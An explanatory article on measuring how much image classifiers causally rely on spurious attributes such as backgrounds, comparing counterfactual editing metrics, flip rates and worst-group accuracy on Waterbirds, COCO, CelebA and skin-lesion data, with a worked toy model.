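# Measuring how far a classifier causally relies on a named attribute

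## What it means for a classifier to rely on an attribute

An image classifier assigns a picture to a class, such as "waterbird" or "landbird". Its developers train it on a large set of labelled pictures, adjusting its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. This training doesn't ensure that the classifier uses the part of the picture the developers had in mind. Most photographs of ducks and gulls have water in the background, so a classifier that had learned to detect water would label most of them correctly but fail on a duck crossing a lawn.

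"Water in the background" is a named attribute, a property of an image that a person can state in words and judge present or absent. It is also a spurious attribute because it goes with a class in the training data but doesn't help define the class. The visible features that define the class, here the bird's shape and plumage, are the core evidence. Researchers have proposed several kinds of metric for how much a classifier uses a spurious attribute. These metrics measure different things, so it helps to define "using the background" first.

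The standard test case is the Waterbirds dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of ocean, lake or forest. In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. A standard neural network trained on these images reached 97.3% accuracy on new images in the same proportions, but 60.0% on its worst combination of bird and background.

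### Association, reliance and cost

Asking whether that network "uses the background" combines three questions. The first is about association, or whether the attribute goes with the class in the data. In Waterbirds it does by construction, which we can know without a classifier. The second is about reliance, or whether changing the background changes the classifier's prediction. The third is about harm, or whether this reliance causes more mistakes on the images the classifier will be used on.

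An attribute can be strongly associated with the label without the classifier relying on it. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) trained networks on coloured handwritten digits, with each digit appearing in its own colour in 99% of the training images, and tested them on images where digit and colour were unrelated. A network trained to name the digit got 50.3% right, compared with 96.4% for one trained on images without the pairing. A network trained to name the colour, with the digit as the spurious attribute, got 99.97% right, compared with 100% without the pairing. The correlation was equally strong in both tasks, but it substantially reduced accuracy only for naming digits. Nam and colleagues' explanation is that a network picks up a spurious attribute only when it is easier to learn than the intended one, and colour is easier to learn than shape.

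That experiment tests reliance indirectly, through accuracy. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, tested it directly in a simpler setting. Each image contained a single bar, and the class was the bar's orientation. In the training data, 90% of horizontal bars were red and 90% of vertical bars were green. When they recoloured the bars in the test images, keeping position and width the same, the network's predictions did not change. With enough training data, it had learned to ignore colour. TCAV, an explanation method based on correlations, still gave colour an importance score of 1.0.

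### Causal reliance

Causal reliance is the change in a classifier's output that results from changing the named attribute and nothing else. The notation for it comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Statisticians write

P(answer = waterbird | background = water)

for the share of "waterbird" answers among photographs that happen to show water. Most of those photographs contain waterbirds, so the share will be high even for a classifier that ignores backgrounds completely. Pearl's do-notation marks a different quantity:

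P(answer = waterbird | do).

This is the share of "waterbird" answers if someone took every photograph, landbirds included, and put water behind the bird while leaving the rest alone. The mix of birds stays the same, so any change in the answers comes from the water. Goyal and colleagues define the effect of an attribute A on a classifier f as the difference between two such averages:

E[f(I) | do(A = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(A = 0)]

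Here I is the image, f(I) is the classifier's output, A is 1 when the attribute is present and 0 when it is absent, and E is the average over images. In medicine, the same quantity is called the average treatment effect.

An attribute affects the classifier's answer in two steps: the world and the camera turn a scene into pixels, and the classifier turns those pixels into a class. Anyone with access to the classifier can run the second step, but the first has to be modelled, and the size of the effect depends on how. For example, "adding water" behind a bird could mean pasting in a stock picture of a lake or photographing the bird on a lake. The definition also assumes that one attribute can change while all others stay fixed. Goyal and colleagues note that this may fail, for instance when two attributes exclude each other. Even when the change is possible, it can be unclear what should stay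 fixed. A duck's legs are hidden when it swims and visible when it stands on grass, so anyone changing the background from grass to water has to decide whether the legs should stay visible.

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) calls a predictor counterfactually invariant if its output stays the same when only the attribute changes, which means it has zero reliance on that attribute. This must hold for every image, so it is stricter than an average effect of zero, which can also occur when effects in opposite directions cancel.

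### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which he labels association, intervention and counterfactual. For the bird classifier they look like this:

- Association: among photographs with water in them, how often does the classifier answer "waterbird"?
- Intervention: how often would it answer "waterbird" if every photograph had water in it?
- Counterfactual: this photograph shows a duck on a lake and the classifier answered "waterbird"; what would it have answered had the same duck stood on grass?

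Data from one level are generally not enough to answer a question from the level above. Pearl's note *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* gives the example of a shop that wants to know what will happen if it doubles a price. The shop cannot work this out from past sales figures, because customers may behave differently at the new price.

The gap can reverse the sign of an effect. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes an invented drug where 74% of the patients who take it survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. If doctors gave it to everyone, 25% would survive, and if they gave it to no one, 40% would. Doctors prescribe the drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure, which occurs only in people with a natural resistance to the disease. The drug helps those people and harms everyone else. The survival figures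 therefore mix the effect of the drug with the kind of patient who gets it, much as the answers on water photographs mix the effect of the water with the kind of bird that swims.

Experiments also leave some causal questions unanswered. Suppose half of all patients survive whether everyone takes a drug or no one does. The drug may do nothing, or it may save half the patients and kill the other half, who would have lived without it. A perfectly run trial would find the same survival rates in both cases. Bareinboim and colleagues show this with two small models that predict the same result for every experiment but give different answers about whether each patient who died would have lived had their treatment been different. They also prove that for almost every system of causes, there is another that produces identical data at a lower level but gives different answers at a higher one. "Almost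 every" means that a system drawn at random from any smooth distribution would have zero probability of being an exception. Researchers can still draw causal conclusions from ordinary data, but they need assumptions from outside the data, such as a diagram of what causes what.

Causal effects are easier to measure in a classifier than in a patient, who cannot both take a drug and not take it. We can run a classifier on a photograph and on an altered copy, then compare the two outputs. The difficulty is getting the altered copy, a conclusion that Penzel and Denzler draw from Pearl's causal hierarchy in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*. They list three sources of altered images: taking new photographs, manipulating existing ones with hand-built rules, and using generative models.

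Without altered copies, statistical independence between the attribute and the output is weak evidence that the classifier doesn't rely on the attribute. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove that no set of statistical independences limits how many outputs an intervention would change. Their simplest case has one yes-or-no attribute and one yes-or-no output. If the output is "yes" half the time whatever the attribute, the attribute might decide the output in none of the cases, all of them, or any share in between.

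Association is still useful for choosing which cues to test. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, starts with ordinary training examples in which a cue is present but the correct label is not the one that usually goes with it. If the classifier predicts that usual label more often on these examples than when the cue is absent, the method then tests the cue with edited texts. This avoids having to edit texts for every cue on the list.

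### Groups, and aligned and conflicting images

Much of the work on spurious attributes sorts images into groups. A group is all the test images that share one class and one value of the attribute. Waterbirds has two classes and two backgrounds, so it has four groups. The survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses the same pairing of class and attribute.

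An image is aligned if its attribute matches the pairing that was common in training, and conflicting if it contradicts that pairing. In Nam and colleagues' test, an image is aligned if a rule that used only the spurious attribute would classify it correctly. Waterbirds on water and landbirds on land are therefore aligned, while waterbirds on land and landbirds on water are conflicting. Conflicting images are scarce in the training data. Sagawa and colleagues had 4,795 training images, of which 56 showed a waterbird on land. For testing, they split each class evenly between the two backgrounds, because the small groups would otherwise have had too few images to measure accuracy well.

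### A toy classifier with known reliance

Nobody knows how much a real network relies on an attribute, so it is hard to tell whether a metric has measured that reliance correctly. One remedy is to build models whose reliance is known. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) introduced a benchmark of 130 object-recognition models, each with an injected reliance and a setting that controls its strength. A much smaller model is enough for comparing metrics by hand.

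The toy classifier adds up evidence from the bird and the background. The bird's contribution varies between photographs, because some birds are large and sharp and others are half hidden. This contribution follows a normal distribution with mean m = 1.5 and standard deviation 1, where positive values point towards the true class. The background always contributes b = 0.5 towards the class it appeared with in training, so it adds 0.5 on aligned images and subtracts 0.5 on conflicting ones. The classifier is right when the sum is positive.

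On aligned images, the sum has mean 1.5 + 0.5 = 2.0. It falls below zero only when the bird's evidence is more than two standard deviations below its mean, which happens 2.3% of the time, so accuracy is 97.7%. On conflicting images, the sum has mean 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0. It falls below zero when the bird's evidence is more than one standard deviation below its mean, which happens 15.9% of the time, so accuracy is 84.1%. Changing only the background from aligned to conflicting therefore lowers accuracy by 13.6 percentage points.

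Those 13.6 points come from photographs where the bird's evidence lies between −0.5 and 0.5. In these, the bird's evidence is too weak to outweigh the background, so the background determines the answer. Goyal and colleagues' formula gives the same figure if the output is 1 for "waterbird" and 0 for "landbird". Replacing land with water raises the share of "waterbird" answers from 84.1% to 97.7% when the bird is a waterbird, and from 2.3% to 15.9% when it is a landbird.

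Whether this reliance lowers overall accuracy depends on what share of the images are aligned. With b set to zero and the bird's evidence unchanged, accuracy is 93.3% whether or not the images are aligned. If 95% of the images are aligned, as in the Waterbirds training set, the classifier that relies on the background does better, at 97.0%. If half are aligned, it does worse, at 90.9%. The two classifiers are equally accurate when about 68% of images are aligned. A developer who tests only on images like the training images will therefore conclude that reliance improves accuracy.

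*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), on models that choose which algorithm to run on a problem, contains a general version of the unfavourable case. Write h for the predictor, y for the correct value, and h̄ for the predictor after averaging out the spurious feature. If that feature has lost its relation to the correct value in deployment, the squared error splits into two parts:

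E[(h − y)²] = E[(h̄ − y)²] + E[(h − h̄)²]

The second part is the variation in output that the spurious feature causes. It is never negative, so under that condition reliance can only add error. In the toy classifier, the condition holds for the half-and-half mix. It does not hold when 95% of images are aligned, and the extra evidence from the background then reduces error.

For now, we assume that the evidence from the bird has the same distribution on both backgrounds and that an edit changes the background perfectly. Both assumptions are idealized, and the metrics disagree when either is relaxed.

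### Four families of metric

Counterfactual editing changes the attribute in an image and measures how the classifier's answer or accuracy changes. This measures reliance directly, provided the edit leaves everything else alone. Worst-group accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on the combination of class and attribute where it does worst, so it measures how badly accuracy can suffer. Ranking methods sort the images of a class by how strongly its spurious cues show. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) defines the spurious gap as the drop in accuracy from the top of that ranking to the bottom, which also measures how much accuracy suffers. Tests of conditional dependence check whether the attribute and the prediction remain statistically linked among images of the same true class. They measure association, but between the attribute and the classifier's prediction instead of between the attribute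 and the class.

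## Editing the attribute and watching the prediction change

A photograph of a duck on a lake and one of a duck on a lawn differ in more than the background. The duck on the lawn may stand in shade or face away from the camera, and either could explain a wrong answer. Replacing the lake in the first photograph with grass keeps the duck, pose and light the same. A trained classifier is a fixed calculation, so if its output differs between the original and the edited copy, the edit caused the difference.

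Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, prefer editing images to comparing groups of natural images, because those groups probably differ in other ways as well. Penzel and Denzler point out that a tester needs only the classifier's outputs and can check the edited images by looking at them. The classifier responds to everything the edit changed, so the argument is weaker if the edit changed more than the attribute.

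### Four measures of change

For each of n test images, x is the image, x′ is its edited copy, y is the true class, f(x) is the predicted class, and p(x) is the probability the classifier gives to one chosen class, such as waterbird. The expression 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and Σ sums over the images.

The counterfactual accuracy drop is the accuracy on the originals minus the accuracy on the copies:

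accuracy drop = (1/n) Σ 1[f(x) = y] − (1/n) Σ 1[f(x′) = y]

The flip rate is the share of images whose predicted class changes:

flip rate = (1/n) Σ 1[f(x) ≠ f(x′)]

Computing the flip rate doesn't require true labels. With two classes, if a fraction *a* of the images goes from right to wrong and a fraction *b* from wrong to right, the accuracy drop is *a* − *b* and the flip rate is *a* + *b*, so the accuracy drop can never exceed the flip rate. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) applies the same flip-rate formula to language models, where about 5% of decisions flip even when an edit only changes punctuation or swaps in a synonym.

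The mean change in class probability also registers changes too small to alter the predicted class:

mean change = (1/n) Σ |p(x) − p(x′)|

Suppose an edit lowers the probability of "waterbird" from 0.95 to 0.55 in one photograph and from 0.51 to 0.49 in another. Only the second photograph counts as a flip, although the edit changed the probability twenty times as much in the first. *DISCO* (2025) extends this measure to attributes with many values, such as an object's position, by averaging over positions drawn evenly from the whole range.

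The causal concept effect is the difference between averages that Goyal and colleagues defined. Calculated from edited pairs, it keeps the sign of each change:

effect = (1/n) Σ [p(image with the attribute) − p(image without it)]

Each pair consists of an original image and its edited copy. Goyal and colleagues trained a classifier to label faces as male or female, using photographs in which 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore glasses. When they removed the glasses from a photograph of one woman, the classifier's probability for "woman" fell from 0.88 to 0.40, an effect of 0.48. With a classifier trained on a 60–40 split, removing the glasses from another photograph lowered the probability only from 0.94 to 0.92.

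If adding water raises the probability of "waterbird" by 0.3 in half the photographs and lowers it by 0.3 in the other half, the causal concept effect is zero, but the mean absolute change is 0.3.

### Flips without a loss of accuracy

The toy classifier shows how far these measures can diverge. It correctly classifies 97.7% of aligned images and 84.1% of conflicting ones. Swapping every background in a test set with equal numbers of each lowers accuracy on the originally aligned images to 84.1% and raises it on the originally conflicting ones to 97.7%. Overall accuracy stays at 90.9%, but 13.6% of the predictions flip.

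The same figures imply an accuracy drop of 13.6 × (2s − 1) percentage points for any mixture in which a share s of the images starts out aligned.

| Aligned images in the test set | Accuracy drop | Flip rate | Causal concept effect of water on "waterbird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13.6 points | 13.6% | 13.6 points |
| 95% | 12.2 points | 13.6% | 13.6 points |
| 50% | 0 points | 13.6% | 13.6 points |
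| 0% | −13.6 points | 13.6% | 13.6 points |

The classifier is the same in every row. A developer who looked only at the accuracy drop on the balanced set would wrongly conclude that it ignores backgrounds, because gains and losses in accuracy cancel out there. Editing only aligned images avoids this cancellation, and so does reporting the flip rate. The causal concept effect also shows that water pushes the answer towards "waterbird". *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) reports the same kind of masking in question answering, where irrelevant context flips individual answers in ways that aggregate accuracy doesn't show.

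The flip rate does not indicate whether reliance is harmful. It is the same in the 95% row, where reliance raises accuracy on the unedited images, and in the 50% row, where reliance lowers it.

### Effects and associations on the same images

Goyal and colleagues tested how much it matters in practice whether one edits images or simply compares those with and without the attribute. They pasted a cut-out object into pictures of bathrooms and showers. Because they could add or remove the object exactly, they knew its true effect.

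When 60% of the bathrooms and 40% of the showers contained the object, adding it changed the classifier's output by 0.13 on average, while the plain difference in output between images with and without it was 0.23. When the shares were 99% and 1%, adding the object changed the output by 0.69, and the plain difference was 0.84. The plain difference overstated the object's effect both times because it also included the difference between bathrooms and showers. The experiment used these two classes because they are easy to confuse. With classes that were easier to tell apart, the classifier learned not to rely on the object, and the effect was zero.

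Most attributes cannot be added or removed so cleanly, so Goyal and colleagues also trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into short codes and rebuilds images from them. It can generate both images in a pair from the same random code, changing only the attribute, or it can encode a real image and rebuild it with the attribute changed. On the coloured bars, with 99% of horizontal bars and 1% of vertical bars red, the true effect of colour was 0.58. The generated pairs gave 0.59 and the rebuilt images 0.30. When half the vertical bars were red, the true effect was 0.39. The generated pairs gave 0.44, but the rebuilt images gave 0.04, which would suggest almost no reliance on colour.

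### Hiding people to test for tennis rackets

SPIRE, a method from Plumb and colleagues, is an early example of using flip rates to search for spurious attributes in ordinary photographs. It uses COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which annotators have outlined the objects. The classifier tested was ResNet18, a standard network that predicts which objects each photograph contains. To hide a person, SPIRE fills the rectangle around them with grey, without covering the object the network is supposed to detect.

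When Plumb and colleagues hid the people in photographs that contained both a person and a tennis racket, the network's racket prediction changed 63% of the time. This flip rate measures how often the prediction depended on the people being visible. Heatmaps of important pixels would have been a poor guide to this dependence. In one photograph, the heatmap seemed to show that the player did not affect the prediction, but the network stopped detecting a racket when the player was hidden and still detected one when only the racket was hidden.

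Plumb and colleagues' other figures come from unedited photographs. The network detected 86.6% of rackets when a person was present and 41.2% when no one was. They call this 45.4-point difference the recall gap. The absence of a person may not explain the whole gap, because those photographs may also be harder in other ways.

They also report a hallucination gap, the difference in accuracy between racket-free photographs with and without a person. Accuracy was only 0.5 points lower when a person was present, but about 40% of the network's mistakes came from photographs with people and no racket, because these photographs are so common. About 54% of COCO images contain a person and only 3% contain a racket, so an error rate of 0.5% on these photographs produces mistakes on about 0.26% of all images. Rackets missed in photographs with people account for about another 0.4%.

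SPIRE repeats the test for many pairs of objects. Of roughly 2,700 pairs with at least 25 training images containing both, 29 had a flip rate of 40% or more. The median flip rate was 7.7% and the mean 10.0%, so the grey boxes alone are unlikely to explain the high rates. Some of the 29 pairs were nearly uncorrelated in the data. For example, people are no more common in photographs with toothbrushes than in others, yet hiding the people often changed the toothbrush prediction. Conversely, when Plumb and colleagues built training sets with strong correlations between 13 pairs of objects, the networks showed little sign of using the correlation for five of the pairs.

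The method removes objects only from photographs that contain both objects in a pair. This makes it less suited to finding negative cues, where one object's presence lowers the network's confidence in another, because such pairs rarely appear together. It did find one such pair, cats and ties.

Plumb and colleagues then added edited images to the training data so that rackets and people were no longer correlated, and did the same for the other pairs. After retraining, the recall gap on natural photographs fell by an average of 14.2% and the hallucination gap by 28.1%. A network trained on images with grey boxes can learn to handle the boxes, which would lower its flip rate without making it rely any less on people in ordinary photographs. A flip rate is therefore weak evidence of improvement if the network has trained on the same kind of edit.

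### Do edits predict mistakes on unedited photographs?

A classifier might respond to artificial edits in ways that never matter in practice. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (Mohammad and Younis, 2026) checked this with models that answer questions about images, such as whether a photograph contains a fork. The study edited 100 photographs so that a cue suggested the wrong answer, for instance by erasing an object and leaving the things that usually surround it. It measured a model's reliance as its error rate after this edit minus its error rate in a matched control condition.

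These scores predicted which models would say that absent objects were present in unedited COCO photographs, even after accounting for some models' general tendency to answer "yes". For text cues, Mohammad and Younis pasted the name of an absent object onto the photograph, then compared the resulting scores with errors on photographs of real objects bearing misleading handwritten stickers. Across nine models not used to design the score, the rank correlation was 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order.

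They also used the scores to choose a model for new sets of photographs in which most questions were misleading. On two collections, the chosen model had an error rate of 18.8%, compared with 30.4% for the model chosen by ordinary error rate. They had predicted an improvement on COCO too, but found none. Reliance measured by editing thus also holds for real photographs, but it doesn't always lead to a better choice of model.

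### Gradual edits and the property gradient

So far, each edit has changed the attribute in a single step, which can miss an effect that rises and then falls along the way. Penzel and Denzler give the example of an age classifier and a young person with brown hair. As the hair turns grey, the predicted age may rise, but when it becomes completely white, the prediction may return to "young" because many young people bleach their hair. Comparing only the predictions for brown and white hair would show no effect.

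Their method makes a series of edits of increasing strength, using a model that edits images according to a written instruction such as "change the fur color to black". The model builds up an image by removing noise in small steps. At each step, it estimates the noise once with the instruction and once without it, and then combines the estimates:

noise removed = estimate without instruction + s × (estimate with instruction − estimate without instruction)

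The guidance scale s controls the strength of the edit. In the experiment with black fur, it rose from 1.05 to 14.7 in steps of 0.15, giving about 90 versions of one photograph. The classifier F then processes every version I_x, where x is the strength of the edit. The final score, which Penzel and Denzler call the expected property gradient magnitude, is the average steepness of the resulting curve over the k versions:

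score = (1/k) Σ |∇F(I_x)|

The symbol ∇ is the slope at strength x, estimated from neighbouring versions. A score of 0.01 means the output moves by an average of one percentage point per step. With only two versions, one with the attribute and one without, the score is the absolute difference between their outputs, which is the size of the causal concept effect for that image.

Random jitter also produces steep slopes, so the score alone cannot distinguish it from a systematic response. Penzel and Denzler therefore add a permutation test. They shuffle the outputs 10,000 times to break their link to the strength of the edit, and recalculate the score each time. They call the result significant if fewer than 1% of the shuffled scores are as extreme as the original.

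#### Cats and dogs

To check the method, Penzel and Denzler trained one network on ordinary photographs of cats and dogs, one on only dark cats and light dogs, and one on only light cats and dark dogs. They report that the network trained on dark cats and light dogs correctly classified 93.9% of test images with that pairing, but only 45.8% of those showing light cats and dark dogs.

They then darkened the fur of a single light-furred dog. The score was 0.0099 for the network trained on ordinary photographs, 0.0109 for the one trained on dark cats and 0.0110 for the one trained on dark dogs. These scores are nearly equal, although the two biased networks changed their predictions and the ordinary one predicted "dog" throughout. The ordinary network's probability for "cat" still rose, and the score counts changes in probability whether or not the predicted class changes. It also adds up the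 sizes of both rises and falls, so a curve that fluctuates can score as high as one that rises steadily from "dog" to "cat".

Averaging over many images separated the networks better. When Penzel and Denzler lightened the fur of all the dark cats in the test set, the scores were 0.0015 for the ordinary network, 0.0047 for the one trained on dark cats and 0.0031 for the one trained on dark dogs.

Changing the background brightness in the single dog photograph gave much lower scores (0.00060, 0.00006 and 0.00013) and changed no predictions, yet all three effects were statistically significant. The permutation test detects whether the output varies systematically with the strength of the edit, so a tiny but smooth response passes it. If every change in output were ten times smaller, the original and shuffled scores would all shrink tenfold and the test result would stay the same. Significance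 is therefore evidence of some dependence, but judging its size requires the score.

Penzel and Denzler also tested whether their score could predict which edits would change a network's prediction. For the network trained on dark cats, it was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 67.7% for the best of six methods that highlight important pixels. This comparison favours their score because they calculate it from the network's outputs on the edited images, and those same outputs determine whether the prediction changes.

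#### Skin lesions

Skin photographs show why edits can be necessary. In the ISIC archive, some pictures of harmless moles (nevi) include brightly coloured patches that researchers had placed next to the mole. A network can learn to treat such a patch as a sign that the lesion is harmless. This is hard to detect with natural images. Plumb and colleagues found too few malignant lesions with patches in ISIC data to estimate accuracy on them.

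Penzel and Denzler gradually blended patches into ten photographs of melanoma, a skin cancer, using five different patches for each. They tested networks of four designs. Some were trained on skin photographs without patches, some on data where half the images of nevi (moles) had patches, and some only on ImageNet, a collection of general photographs.

| Network | Skin photographs without patches | Half of nevi with patches | ImageNet only |
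|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.00061 | 0.00531 | 0.00062 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.00018 | 0.00495 | 0.00066 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 0.00001 | 0.00519 | 0.00081 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.00016 | 0.00208 | 0.00129 |

Training with patches gave the highest score for every design. In the three convolutional networks (all but ViT-B/16), the patches also changed the average prediction from melanoma to harmless. Ordinary accuracy was a much weaker sign of this reliance. On skin photographs without patches, the ResNet18 trained with them was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 86.7% for the one trained without them.

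Reliance can also change during training while the network keeps classifying the original image correctly. Penzel and Denzler studied networks that classify faces as young or old. After each round of training, they gradually turned the hair grey in a photograph of one young person. A DenseNet121 network pretrained on ImageNet changed its prediction during the edit at 86 of 101 checkpoints, while one that started with random weights did so at 5. Both classified the unedited photograph correctly after every round.

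### Letting the classifier steer the edit

All these methods start by editing a chosen attribute. Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, start with the prediction instead. They alter an image to lower the output of the classifier under test, then use a second classifier, trained to recognize the named attribute, to check whether that attribute also changed.

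An autoencoder first turns the image into a code z. The method calculates which small change to z would lower the tested classifier's output fastest, and moves the code in that direction:

new code = z − λ × (gradient of the tested classifier's output)

The step size λ grows until the output has fallen by 0.6 or starts to rise again. The autoencoder then rebuilds an image from the new code, which keeps the result closer to a plausible photograph than changing pixels directly would. Both classifiers process the images rebuilt from the old and new codes, and the final measure is a ratio:

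relative change = change in the attribute classifier's output ÷ change in the tested classifier's output

A value near 1 means that both outputs fell together. A value near 0 means that the attribute classifier's output hardly changed, and a negative value means that it rose.

To test the method, Cohen and colleagues added 0.3 times the output of an arched-eyebrows classifier to the output of a smile classifier. On the photograph they show, the relative change for arched eyebrows was 0.01 with the original smile classifier and 0.97 with the altered one. The method clearly detected the added cue, but a weight of only 0.3 produced a value close to the maximum, so the relative change is not a reliable measure of how strongly a classifier relies on an attribute.

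On Waterbirds, Cohen and colleagues compared a standard network with two others. One was trained with Sagawa and colleagues' method, which minimizes the error on the worst group, and the other with extra weight on images that a first round of training had got wrong. The relative change with a classifier for water was 0.25 for the worst-group network, 0.35 for the standard one and 0.42 for the reweighted one. Networks with a lower relative change were more accurate on images whose background contradicted the class. Their areas under the curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, were 0.92, 0.69 and 0.65 respectively.

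The method can also distinguish between attributes that are correlated in the training labels and attributes that a classifier uses. Among face classifiers, "male" and "big nose" showed little alignment, although they were strongly correlated in the training labels. "Pointy nose" and "smiling" were strongly aligned despite being only weakly correlated.

With the direction reversed, the relative change shows whether the attribute classifier responds when an edit lowers the output. This can differ from causal reliance if the attribute classifier has a spurious cue of its own. Cohen and colleagues describe a cow classifier and a chicken classifier that both respond to beaches, and these would appear aligned even if neither responded to the other's animal. The method can also miss a cue that the autoencoder fails to represent, and the autoencoder they used for Waterbirds had difficulty altering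 the birds' features.

Starting from the classifier is still useful for finding attributes to test. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* automates this search with a language model that proposes a cue, edits or generates images to test it, and revises the proposal when the classifier's scores don't support it. It found that CLIP, a widely used image model, recognizes teachers partly by classroom backgrounds, and that YOLOv8, an object detector, uses crosswalks to detect pedestrians. Its final check compares newly generated images with and without the cue. These images can differ in other ways too, so comparing edited copies of the same image is a more direct test of reliance.

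## Comparing accuracy across groups: worst-group accuracy

Comparing accuracy across groups requires only labels, whereas editing requires a tool that changes the attribute and leaves everything else alone. A tester labels each test image with its class and attribute, runs the classifier and computes its accuracy separately for each group. If the test images are ordinary photographs, editing flaws can't cause the mistakes, and a low score for one group means that people who submit such images often get wrong answers.

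Sagawa and colleagues also argue that worst-group accuracy is useful because developers rarely know what mix of groups a classifier will be used on. For any mix, overall accuracy is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it cannot fall below the lowest of them. The worst-group accuracy measured in a test is therefore a floor on overall accuracy in use, provided the images within each group stay like those in the test.

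Worst-group accuracy can change a lot while average accuracy changes little. Sagawa and colleagues' standard Waterbirds network had 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% worst-group accuracy. Training the same kind of network with a strong penalty on large weights gave 95.7% and 21.3%, and stopping after one pass through the data gave 93.8% and 6.7%.

### Four measures from the same accuracies

Write acc(y, a) for the accuracy on images of class y with attribute value a. Researchers combine these group accuracies in several ways:

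worst-group accuracy = the smallest acc(y, a)

bias-conflicting accuracy = accuracy on all conflicting images together

within-class gap = acc(y, aligned value) − acc(y, conflicting value)

average-to-worst gap = average accuracy − worst-group accuracy

For the toy classifier, worst-group accuracy and bias-conflicting accuracy are both 84.1%. The within-class gap is 13.6 points in both classes, the same as the accuracy drop from editing aligned images. SPIRE's recall gap for tennis rackets was also a within-class gap.

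The gap between average and worst-group accuracy depends on the test set as well as the classifier. For the toy classifier, it is 12.9 points if 95% of the test images are aligned and 6.8 points if half are. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) treats a small gap as a sign of robustness, which makes sense only for classifiers tested on the same mix of images. Published averages don't always use the same mix. For standard training on Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues report an average of 97.3%, which they got by testing on equal numbers of aligned and conflicting images, then weighting the groups by their shares of the training set. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, list a lower average, 84.1%, even though their worst-group accuracy is higher, at 69.1% compared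 with 60.0%.

### Waterbirds, where researchers chose the backgrounds

The cut-out birds in Waterbirds come from CUB, a collection of bird photographs labelled with each bird's species and exact outline. Sagawa and colleagues labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. The backgrounds come from Places, a collection of scene photographs. The land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forests.

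Sagawa and colleagues don't say how they chose which test birds to put on water and which on land. According to the documentation in Azizimj's *group_DRO*, a copy of their code, rerunning the script that builds the dataset gives different images because of random seeds. This suggests that they assigned the backgrounds at random, although a seed could also affect other steps, such as the choice of lake.

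If backgrounds were assigned at random within each class, the within-class gap estimates the effect of the background on accuracy, as in a randomised experiment. The waterbirds on land then differ from those on water only by chance in size, blurriness or how unusual they are. However, the gap measures the effect of a pasted background, and a real duck on a lawn may look different from a cut-out duck in a bamboo forest. Each test bird also appears on only one background, so the gap gives the net effect on accuracy but not the flip rate, which requires testing the same bird on both.

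### CelebA, where nobody assigned the attribute

CelebA is a collection of photographs of celebrities' faces. Sagawa and colleagues trained classifiers to predict hair colour, blond or dark, with gender as the spurious attribute. Of the 162,770 training images, only 1,387 show blond men. A standard network was 94.8% accurate on average but 41.1% accurate on its worst group.

Those figures show that the network often fails on one group, but they are weaker evidence of why. Photographs of blond men may differ from those of blond women in hair length, lighting or shade of blond, and any of these could make the hair colour harder to recognise. Random assignment would have balanced such differences, but in CelebA the within-class gap combines their effects with whatever effect gender has on the prediction.

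### CLIP's accuracy by bird and background

CLIP learns from images and their captions and can classify a new image without further training by comparing it with written class names. Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, tested three such models on the Waterbirds test set: a CLIP they trained themselves, OpenAI's CLIP, and CLIPpy, a modified version meant to better represent where objects are.

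| Accuracy (%) | CLIP, own training | CLIP, OpenAI | CLIPpy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 80.2 | 88.3 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds on land | 48.1 | 70.1 | 74.9 |
| Landbirds on land | 71.7 | 99.1 | 84.1 |
| Landbirds on water | 38.8 | 90.5 | 80.0 |
| Within-class gap, waterbirds | 32.1 | 18.2 | 2.0 |
| Within-class gap, landbirds | 32.9 | 8.6 | 4.1 |
| Worst group | 38.8 | 70.1 | 74.9 |

CLIPpy and OpenAI's CLIP differ by 4.8 points in worst-group accuracy, but the accuracy gap between backgrounds for waterbirds is nine times as large for CLIP. CLIP's higher overall accuracy offsets much of that gap in the worst-group figure. Ranasinghe and colleagues reported the gap because they wanted to know how far the background influences predictions, whereas most earlier work had reported worst-case performance.

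Their unusual scoring rule ignored the parts of an image that a model labelled as background, and the results varied substantially with the names and phrases used for the classes. The same model could therefore have different gaps with other prompts or another scoring rule.

### Why the minimum is an indirect measure of reliance

In the toy classifier, the bird contributes evidence with mean m, and the background adds or subtracts b. Writing Φ(z) for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, we get

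worst-group accuracy = Φ(m − b)

within-class gap = Φ(m + b) − Φ(m − b)

The first formula depends only on the difference between m and b. A classifier with m = 1 and b = 0 ignores the background, while in one with m = 3 and b = 2, the background determines 15.9% of the answers. Both have a worst-group accuracy of 84.1%, as does the original toy classifier with m = 1.5 and b = 0.5.

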